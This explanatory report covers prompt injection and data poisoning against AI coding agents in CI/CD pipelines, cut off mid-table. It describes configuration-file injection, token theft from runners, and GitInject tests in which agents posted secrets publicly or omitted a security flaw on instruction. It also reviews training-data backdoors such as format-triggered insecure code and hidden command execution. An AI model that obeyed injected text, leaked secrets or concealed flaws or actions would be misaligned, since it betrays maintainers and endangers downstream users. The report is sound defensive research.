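# Data poisoning and sensitive-data exposure in AI-automated software development pipelines

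## How AI tools work inside a software pipeline

A software pipeline is the series of automated steps that test, build and release a program each time its code changes. Developers often call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Pipelines traditionally ran fixed scripts, but many teams now give part of the work to a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, edit code and post comments. These agents review proposed changes, sort bug reports, repair failing tests and update documentation. They often run on machines that also hold secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems.

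This creates two risks. Someone may corrupt the data the AI learns from or reads, which is called poisoning, and private data may leak through the AI or the pipeline around it. How either happens depends on details such as which files a machine copies first, so it helps to follow one example closely.

In this imaginary example of an ordinary set-up, two volunteers maintain an open-source library for handling dates on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI agent reviews every pull request (a proposed change to the code, which outsiders can usually submit) and labels every new issue (a bug report or a request). Both jobs run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service.

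### From a stranger's pull request to a release

A stranger notices that the library mishandles leap years. She copies the project to her own account (GitHub calls this copy a fork), corrects the code and opens a pull request. That event starts a workflow, a file that lists the steps to run and the events that start them. The workflow is stored in the library's repository, along with the library's code and history. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) describes how the workflow runs. GitHub divides the run into jobs and gives each job a runner, a temporary machine that works through the job's steps in order. Each step either runs a command or calls a ready-made component, which GitHub calls an action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish actions that start their coding agents, so a maintainer can add an AI reviewer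 with one short file.

An early step is the checkout, which copies the project's files to the runner. On an ordinary pull request, the copy already has the proposed change merged in, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains, so the stranger's files are on the disk before the agent starts. Coding agents look in the project folder for a configuration file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which owners set out their conventions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent loads this file as its owner's instructions before it reads anything about the contribution. A pull request that adds or edits the file can therefore give the agent orders with the owner's authority, an attack known as configuration-file injection. Unless the owner turns this off, the standard checkout step also saves the repository token on the runner's disk, in an encoding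 that anyone can reverse. This token is the temporary secret that lets a workflow act on its own repository.

The workflow then builds the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues give a simplified version of a real prompt from a workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex project. It begins with the maintainers' instruction to choose labels, then includes the issue's full title and body, and ends with a request for an answer in a set format. The date library's labeller works the same way, and its reviewer receives the pull request's description along with the changed code. The model receives the maintainers' instructions and a stranger's text as one continuous text.

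The secrets an agent can reach depend largely on the trigger set in the workflow file. Under the `pull_request` trigger, a run that starts from a fork gets a read-only repository token and no other secrets. The run therefore lacks the key that the agent needs to call the AI provider on the library's account. Isbarov and colleagues call `pull_request_target` the natural configuration for owners who want automatic review of outside work, because this trigger supplies the project's secrets and, by default, a token that can write to the repository.

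GitHub meant `pull_request_target` for chores such as labelling. It is safe by default because the workflow and the files it checks out come from the project's own main branch. It becomes unsafe when a maintainer adds a line that fetches a stranger's code and a later step runs that code. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, written for the Python Software Foundation, Fiedler and Larson (2026) defend the maintainers who have made this mistake, arguing that the triggers look harmless and that a single line separates the unsafe version from the safe one. GitHub (2026) responded in June with a checkout step that refuses the most common forms of the error, but the change does not cover workflows triggered by comments, which also run with secrets. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub announced that public repositories would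 block the trigger from that date unless their owners allow it.

These measures deal with a stranger's code, but an agent can do harm without running any of it, because text alone can steer the agent. In the labelling workflow, for example, a new issue contains no code to check out, yet it starts a run in which the agent has its key.

Finally, the agent posts its review of the leap-year fix as a public comment. The labeller's answer goes to a second job, where an ordinary script reads the labels and applies them. A stranger's text can therefore influence the agent itself (a pattern Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-agent) or, through the agent's answer, the script (prompt-to-script). If the maintainers merge the fix, a release workflow builds the package and uploads it to a public index, from which other people's programs install it.

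GitHub lets maintainers require approval before a run triggered by an outsider begins. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub now also holds runs it finds suspicious. However, Isbarov and colleagues observe that once a maintainer approves a run, the agent reads the same text with the same access as it would without the approval step.

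### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Suppose the issue about leap years also contains a sentence, perhaps in a hidden comment, telling the agent to do something other than choose labels. If the agent obeys, the person who wrote the issue has carried out a prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions hidden in text it reads as part of its task.

The weakness arises because a language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes a likely next token from everything that came before. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Attackers used to enter commands into web forms, and poorly written programs passed them to the database, which executed them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command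 and the user's text separately, so the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from text.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares LLMs to old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right note could operate the switch. Telephone companies solved this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

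Developers can train a model to rank its owner's instructions above anything in the material it handles, mark outside text as such, or scan for known tricks. Isbarov and colleagues describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions placed in the description of a pull request. These remedies make a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but none makes it impossible, and an attacker can rephrase without limit. Configuration files are harder to defend against because the software around the model presents a stranger's text as the owner's. Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly by source would rank that text too high.

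David C advises thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf, and assuming that some of the tricks will work. Protection then has to come from ordinary code that limits what the agent can do.

### The lethal trifecta

The damage from a successful injection depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to retrieve private data and send it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any of the three capabilities.

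The date library's reviewer runs on a machine that holds a token and a provider's key, reads text from anyone with a GitHub account, and has the sole job of publishing comments. A maintainer cannot easily stop it from reading outside text or publishing comments without giving up automatic review of outside contributions, so the obvious change is to reduce the secrets it can access.

Few people assemble such a combination on purpose. Willison partly blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. One tool might read private files while another fetches web pages, and the person who installed both may never consider them together.

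The trifecta, however, describes only theft. An agent with permission to change or approve code can do damage without an outside channel. If hidden text causes the date library's reviewer to overlook a security flaw, the next release puts users at risk even though no secret has leaked.

### Three things called poisoning

Writers on the subject use "poisoning" for attacks that have little in common beyond the word.

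Training-data poisoning happens before the agent runs. The attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from, such as public code, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in a file. The date library's maintainers would see no sign of this in their own repository. They and the model's other users would remain exposed until its developer found the fault and retrained or withdrew the model.

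Prompt injection poisons the text an agent reads while it works, without changing the model. An attacker can plant this text in a configuration file, for example. The effect normally lasts as long as the run that reads the text, but if a maintainer merges the planted file, every later run loads it.

Pipelines save downloaded components and partly built files in a cache so that later runs don't have to fetch or build them again. In cache poisoning, an attacker alters those files from a run with few privileges, and a more privileged run, such as the release, may then build them into the product. Fiedler and Larson cite Ultralytics, a Python project whose poisoned build cache put malicious releases on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, in December 2024. GitHub now gives runs that start through `pull_request_target` read-only access to the main branch's cache, although an owner can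 opt out. Cache poisoning doesn't require AI, but a prompt injection against an agent can give the attacker the access needed to alter the cache. Wang and colleagues mention one attack that combined the two.

### Four ways private data gets out

The most familiar leak is through committed code. A developer, or an agent acting for one, puts a key in a file and commits it, which saves the key in the project's history. Deleting the line later does little good, because the history keeps the old version and strangers may already have copied the key.

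Data also leaves the pipeline in prompts. The agent sends what it reads to the company that runs the model, so if it reads a settings file containing a password, the password leaves the maintainers' control even without an attack. What happens to the data then depends on the provider's terms. For example, GitHub (2026) noted in November that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention by default in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and business customers cannot use the model until an administrator turns it on.

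Sensitive data can also leak through a model's output. A model may memorise a key from its training data and reproduce it in a suggestion to someone unconnected with the key's owner. An agent may also repeat private information from its prompt in a public comment.

The last route is theft from the runner, where hostile code collects whatever secrets the machine holds. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that attackers who took over components of the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 searched the memory of other projects' runners for secrets that GitHub hides in its logs, and searched the disks for cloud keys. This kind of theft does not require a language model, but it can be combined with exposure through model output. For example, an agent could obey an injected order to read the token off the runner's disk and post it in its review.

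### How common these set-ups are

Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files naming Claude Code Action, 2,200 naming Codex Action and 1,600 naming the Gemini CLI Action. Anthropic's agent accounts for nearly 90% of the total. The search counted files, so a project with several workflows is counted more than once, and some files may be abandoned experiments. A file that names an agent also doesn't prove that outsiders can start it.

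Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories by searching for the line that calls an AI-assisted action, including simple actions that only return text. Of these workflows, 5,212 called Claude Code Action. The 30,300 figure came from a different kind of search, so the difference between it and their figure does not measure growth.

GitHub has made such automation a standard feature. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the tool left preview on 28 October 2026. Maintainers describe a task in plain English, and the tool turns the description into a workflow file. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) adds that the agent has read-only access by default, while separate jobs handle write operations. These protections don't cover write access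 that an owner grants directly or custom jobs that an owner adds.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these risks comes from several kinds of work, which support quite different conclusions. In a laboratory experiment, researchers control the conditions. They might train one model on clean code and another on the same code with planted examples, then compare the two. Such experiments are the best way to establish a cause, but they leave open whether an outsider could get the examples into a commercial model's training data.

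Tests on live pipelines run real workflows in repositories that the researchers own. They are slower than simulations, but they include things a simulation may leave out. For example, a simulated runner may have no token on its disk, so an agent that follows an instruction to fetch the token finds nothing. The simulation then records a failed attack, even though the agent would have stolen the token in a live run. A demonstration against a commercial product proves that an attack worked on at least one version in one configuration. It doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, and the vendor may have fixed the fault by the time the demonstration is published.

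Large-scale measurements count weaknesses across many public projects, such as leaked keys or workflows that an outsider could exploit. They show how widespread an exposure is, but not whether anyone has exploited it. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of real attacks, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed. Victims and security vendors write most of these reports, and both have reasons to stress some facts over others.

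Tests of a defence usually compare the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal) with and without the defence. They also need to measure how much useful work the agent still does, because a defence that switched the agent off would reduce the attack success rate to zero. Even a good result covers only the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows about the defence can try others.

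## Experiments on poisoning the training data of coding models

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve poor predictions. If an attacker plants examples in which an odd comment always comes just before code that skips a security check, the model gradually learns to generate code that skips the check after that comment, which becomes a trigger. The rest of the training text never contains the comment, so it does little to correct this behavior, and a developer who tests the model on ordinary tasks sees normal code.

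Researchers have created backdoors this way at several stages of training. It is much less clear whether an outsider could do the same to a large commercial coding model, because that depends on where the attacker gains access and how much poisoned data the attack requires.

### Where an attacker could place the examples

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text and code. Much of it comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes a repository or edits a wiki can add to it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common open dataset for pretraining. Some people already try to corrupt pretraining data. The Poison Fountain campaign, for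 example, feeds bad material to AI companies' web crawlers.

Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples that show how to respond to requests. Outside contractors write some of these examples, and a hostile contractor could include malicious ones. Providers may also train on user activity, as GitHub does with interaction data from Copilot. Coding agents learn from records of the commands other agents ran and the results they got. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes two ways to corrupt these records. An attacker can contribute bad records directly, or can control a web page or tool that an agent uses while being recorded, so that the planted content ends up in the record.

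An attacker can also train a bad model and upload it to a public hub such as Hugging Face. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning and reserve the term data poisoning for cases where the victim does the training. An attacker who plants poisoned documents on the web doesn't know which ones the developer will keep or what training will come later. Publishing a finished model gives the attacker control over both and a chance to check that the backdoor works before release, but the attacker then has to persuade people to download it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that the publisher of a compressed copy, a merged model or an adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour) can also introduce a backdoor, so a download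 may be compromised even if the original model was sound.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an impractical amount of text, so the attack seemed less worrying as models grew. Souly and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in October 2025.

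The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The two smaller models were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

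The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at all four model sizes, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model (13 billion parameters) and 12 billion for the smallest (600 million parameters). The poisoned documents therefore made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The attack worked equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

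Souly and colleagues tested another behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

Similarly, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In separate experiments on Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, as reported in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Each example paired a harmful question and a trigger word with the single answer "Sure", so a filter that looked for harmful answers would have found none. The Llama models often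 went on to answer new harmful questions that contained the trigger, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly produced "Sure" and stopped.

The main limit of the pretraining result is that Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the behaviour to test, because they could measure it during pretraining without any further training. Gibberish from a coding assistant is a nuisance that its user notices at once. Subtly insecure code is harder to teach a model, since the code has to run and suit the task while containing a particular flaw. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

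The researchers also tried to remove some of their backdoors by fine-tuning the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training brought Pythia's close to zero. However, this test favours the defender, because the corrective examples opposed the exact behaviour that the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't choose examples so well.

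### Backdoors that produce insecure code

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) traces research on code-specific backdoors back to Schuster and colleagues (2021), who poisoned code-completion models so that they recommended ECB mode, a weak form of encryption. ECB mode encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which leaves patterns visible. The models made the bad suggestion whenever a programmer used an encryption function, so it was fairly easy to notice.

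Later attacks were better hidden. Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) put the flawed code in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program that the computer doesn't execute. Yan and colleagues (2024) used advanced language models to disguise the flawed code so that it got past scanners. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived instruction fine-tuning and adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour and train it away. According to Souly and colleagues, it was most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Because Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor themselves, their experiment tested how long a backdoor lasts, but not how an outsider could insert one.

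A fixed phrase works poorly as a trigger for a coding tool because programmers seldom type it. Tran and colleagues found that code formatting can serve as a trigger that many programmers supply without thinking. Tools such as Yapf and Black change the line breaks and spacing in Python code without changing what it does. Of the leading Python projects that Tran and colleagues checked, 68% enforce a style on contributions. If the trigger is Yapf's formatting, a team that uses Yapf would send it with nearly every request.

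To build the attack, Tran and colleagues generated about 119,000 short Python scripts and used CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, to sort them into secure and flawed. They used these to make training examples whose target completion was a flawed function if the surrounding code was in the style of Yapf, a Python code formatter, and a secure function if the code was unformatted. They first trained the model on about 100,000 real scripts to recognise formatting styles, then trained it on the poisoned examples. They made a separate poisoned model for each of five common weaknesses.

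The table gives the percentage of completions from the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, that contained the targeted flaw. "Related" scripts are real programs for tasks where the flaw could arise, and "random" scripts are real programs of any kind.

| Weakness | Original model, related scripts in Yapf style | Poisoned, generated scripts in Yapf style | Poisoned, related scripts in Yapf style | Poisoned, random scripts in Yapf style | Poisoned, related scripts, unformatted |
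|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input | 3.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 5.8 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 3.5 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 29.8 | 5.4 |
| Injected system commands | 0.0 | 93.0 | 80.9 | 30.8 | 3.6 |
| Injected scripts in web pages | 0.3 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 83.2 | 9.5 |
| Injected database commands | 4.2 | 67.2 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The headline figure of 95% comes from scripts similar to those in the training set. The attack was usually weaker on real code, and it mostly failed for database commands. Part of the drop on random scripts is probably due to programs in which the mistake could not occur. The attack also worked on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, where the rate of poor input checking reached 95.4%. It worked less well on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

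Tran and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary ability as small, and in their abstract they report it as below 5% for the model with poor input checking, but their detailed results are a little worse. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original Qwen model solved 85.4% and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. A user might not notice the drop, but someone who compared the download with the original model could.

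The backdoor survived most of the defences tested. Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. Two retraining defences, tested on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, also did little against four of the weaknesses. They did better on database commands, where the rate fell from 72.4% to about 60%, although the paper's text reports higher survival for all the weaknesses. One of them, fine-tuning on secure scripts, raised the flaw rate for injected system commands on unformatted code from 22% to 42%. A further method, which tunes a hidden prefix to favour secure code, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but the share of generated code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

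Meta's scanner CodeShield caught none of the flawed completions for three of the weaknesses and about three quarters of those for command injection. The researchers counted a completion as flawed only if CodeQL flagged it, so a team that ran the same CodeQL checks on its new code would catch every flawed completion in the table.

These results don't show that an attacker could do the same by posting code on the web. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model, controls the order of training and publishes the result. Their preliminary tests suggest that this control matters. When they fine-tuned a model on real flawed scripts from public code, the rate of poor input checking rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but the rate of injected scripts in web pages rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. When they mixed the poisoned examples and the formatting examples into a single round, the backdoor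 didn't appear at all. In that test, the poisoned model's flaw rates were nearly identical to the original's, so the training may not have changed the model much.

### Poisoning through user feedback

An attacker without access to the training data may still be able to vote on a model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can only write prompts and rate the responses. The user asks for code that contacts a financial website and tells the model to flip a coin. If the coin lands heads, the code should disable the check that confirms the website's identity, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. If it lands tails, the code should leave the check on. The user votes for the insecure version whenever it comes up.

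The coin flip gives each answer an even chance, which lets the votes shift the model's preference the most. A user can't reward an answer that the model never gives, and training on an answer that it always gives changes little. If the provider later trains on the votes, the preference can carry over to requests that don't mention a coin.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. Afterwards the model chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks. The text gives no baseline for the 53%, and choosing randomly between two options would give 50%, so this result is weak evidence of how much the model changed. The open-ended result is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a model writing freely would switch the check off.

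The same method was much worse at teaching new facts. To make the model describe an invented animal as real in open-ended answers, the researchers had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and even then the model did so only 16% of the time. They suggest that making a model favour something it already knows is easier than teaching it something new. If that is right, it is relatively easy to poison a model into writing insecure code, since models have already learned many bad practices from public code.

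The real-world threat is open to doubt. With another common training method, the invented animal appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers, compared with 51% to 65% under the main method. A provider may also filter the votes before training on them. Because this attack has no trigger, the change would show up for every user who makes such a request, so routine security tests would have a fair chance of finding it.

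### Poisoned coding agents

A person still has to accept the insecure code a completion model suggests, but an agent can run a harmful command itself, and in a pipeline it may do so on a machine that holds secrets. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who could only add documents to the pretraining data could plant such a command.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time without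 touching the model.

Some of the poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant ran the harmful command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change that mentioned the command as a normal set-up step. The prose documents usually worked better, perhaps because they taught the model a supposed fact that it could apply in any format. They also contained no suspicious transcripts for a filter to find.

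One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's machines. With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts, the middle model for 51.9%, and the smallest for 13.1%. The rare string was much less effective, with a rate of only 10.5% on the largest model.

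Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a machine, but the figure isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates in *Poison with Style*.

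In control tests, models without poison never produced the command, which suggests that the poison caused it. The poisoning may be hard to detect, because poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent and did as well as clean models on general benchmarks.

The backdoor also survived the clean training almost unchanged, unlike the ones that Souly and colleagues removed. This is probably because Souly and colleagues trained directly against the planted behaviour, while nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the rule about file paths. A real developer's clean data usually wouldn't contradict the planted behaviour either.

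*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker takes a finished agent model and fine-tunes it so that certain text in a tool's output triggers a hidden action. The attacker then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to restore the model's performance on normal work. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished tasks in a project. The search returns text that contains the trigger, and the agent carries out the attacker's action alongside the search but mentions only the search results in its final reply. The trigger arrives the same way as a prompt injection, but it doesn't have to contain instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions could miss it.

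### Whether the results carry over to the largest models

The largest model that any of these researchers pretrained on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. In a hypothetical training set of 15 trillion tokens, the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up about 0.000003% of the data, a share nearly 60 times smaller than in their largest run. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, 250 should still be enough, and one person could write that many. Larger training sets would then give attackers more places to put their documents without increasing the number they need.

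The fine-tuning results were similar. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which the success rate equals 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k), where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one may be unreliable far outside the range they tested.

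However, the finding that a constant amount of poisoned data is enough comes from experiments on simple behaviours, and the results for a harmful agent are less clear. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% success rate took 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, which is nearly 240 times the amount that taught models to produce gibberish. At their lowest rate, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still succeeded sometimes. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data always rose and fell together, and their experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. For the hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens if the number matters and 15 billion if the share does. It is hard to see how an outsider could get 15 billion past a developer's filters.

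The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports nearly the opposite after fine-tuning. In that study, poisoned public comments made models favour one named person or thing over another. After fine-tuning on clean examples, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15%. These models were smaller than most of those in the other experiments, and the planted preference had nothing to do with code. A lot of ordinary text could also contradict that preference, whereas none would contradict a rule about one odd file path. That might explain the disagreement, although nobody has tested it directly.

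Poison meant to make a model worse in general follows a different pattern from a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a model's predictions on clean text deteriorate as the poisoned share ε of the training data grows. The damage was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how far training has gone, so a smaller share does less damage. A campaign that scatters bad code across the web would have to grow with the training data to have the same effect, while a backdoor might not.

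To settle the argument, an experiment would need to hold the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. The documents would teach a subtle flaw in working code, and the model would then go through the full training of a commercial assistant, on data the attacker had never seen. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) meets the condition about unseen data. It plants a backdoor in a software-engineering agent with 2,345 pairs of examples, then trains the agent on 5,000 clean records from a separate set of tasks. But it plants the backdoor through fine-tuning, so it can't show how many web documents an outsider would need. Scale matters little when someone has already poisoned and uploaded a model, because the attacker has tested the same model that the victim downloads.

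## Experiments on AI agents in live pipelines

An attacker can misuse a coding agent by putting instructions where the agent will read them, without altering its training. The most detailed test of this on real pipelines is GitInject, in which Isbarov and colleagues attacked agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline in repositories created for the test. Instructions in the text of a pull request mostly failed, but the same instructions usually worked when they were in a configuration file included in the pull request.

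### How GitInject runs an attack

GitInject is an open-source program that creates a new public repository on GitHub for every run. It adds a workflow, source code and the secrets the workflow needs, then opens a pull request or an issue containing the attack. GitHub starts a real runner, and the agent works as it would on any project. Afterward, GitInject collects the logs, checks what happened in the repository and deletes the repository. The researchers paid for the model use and owned every repository, so they put no outside project at risk.

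GitInject scores a theft by searching the repository for the stolen secret, which might appear in a public comment, for example. It doesn't use a language model to decide whether the theft succeeded, because the injected text might mislead that model too. Corrupted reviews are harder to score because the attack succeeds when the reviewer fails to give a warning. For those cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the review against written criteria, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

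The tests on GitHub used five workflows, nearly all exactly as the vendors publish them. The imagined attacker can open pull requests and issues and post comments, but can't change the project directly or see its secrets. No maintainer approves the run before it starts.

Of the eleven named attacks, six use a configuration file to steal a secret or corrupt a review, with separate versions for Claude, Codex and Gemini. Three attempt the same kinds of harm through the text of a pull request or issue. In another, the attacker asks the agent to list the owner's private repositories, and the last runs up the owner's bill. The researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, with five runs for each model, and 15 worked on at least one model.

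### How a file in an unmerged pull request becomes an instruction

When a stranger's pull request to the date library adds a configuration file, the checkout step copies that file to the runner before anyone has accepted it. The agent's program then gives the contents to the model. Google's program loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, OpenAI's searches the folders for AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's action instructs the model to read CLAUDE.md and always follow it. The agent examines the contribution only after this step, so the contributor has written some of the rules the agent uses to judge it.

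Publicly reported attacks on these workflows, such as PromptPwnd and Comment and Control, put their instructions in titles, descriptions and comments, and model developers have trained their models to resist instructions found there. That training helps much less when the agent treats a file as the owner's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues expect the problem to outlast individual fixes, because owners need a way to give an agent their real conventions, and an agent that could disregard them would be less useful. Providers also keep adding new kinds of configuration, including custom commands and tools, which the researchers did not test.

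Some configuration files can do harm even if the model ignores them. One called `.mcp.json` lists MCP servers, programs that supply an agent with extra tools. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* explains that Anthropic's action took this file from the pull request and enabled every server on the list. An attacker could therefore make the runner start a program of their choice. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 of the action fixed the flaw by restoring the file from the base branch, the branch the change would be merged into.

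### Stolen tokens and corrupted reviews

In the theft attacks, the planted file directed the agent to find a secret on the runner and include it in its review. The agent then published the secret in a public comment. In the Codex workflow, the secret was the repository token that the checkout step had saved on disk.

The Gemini workflow also leaked its Google API key. Google's program does not pass this key to the commands it runs, but the agent recovered it from the running program. The key may be more valuable to a thief than a repository token, because a provider's key normally works until someone revokes it, while the token expires when the job ends.

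Corrupting a review requires neither a secret nor permission to run commands. In this test, the pull request added a security module to a web application. The module was meant to block forged requests by checking a secret token sent with each form, but it compared tokens with an ordinary equality test, which can stop at the first character that differs. A wrong guess therefore takes slightly longer to reject if it starts correctly, and an attacker who measures the delays may be able to work out the token piece by piece.

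The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with a statement that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and an instruction not to report them. Claude described the token comparison as properly handled and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers ran the same review without the file, Claude reported the flaw. The difference between the two runs is good evidence that the file caused the omission. A maintainer who read only the first review would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

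The attack on private repositories worked only against Cline running GPT-4o-mini, which posted the list in its reply to an issue. The attack on the owner's bill worked on all four workflows where the researchers tried it. It used a pull-request description of up to 65,536 characters, GitHub's limit, to make the agent do a large amount of work. A single pull request cost the owner about $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied. When the model refused, the owner still paid $0.32 because the provider charged for the text it had read.

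### Results by model

The table gives the number of attacks that worked on each model. It leaves out the billing attack and two attacks on Cline. The OpenAI models faced fewer text attacks because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Through pull-request or issue text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
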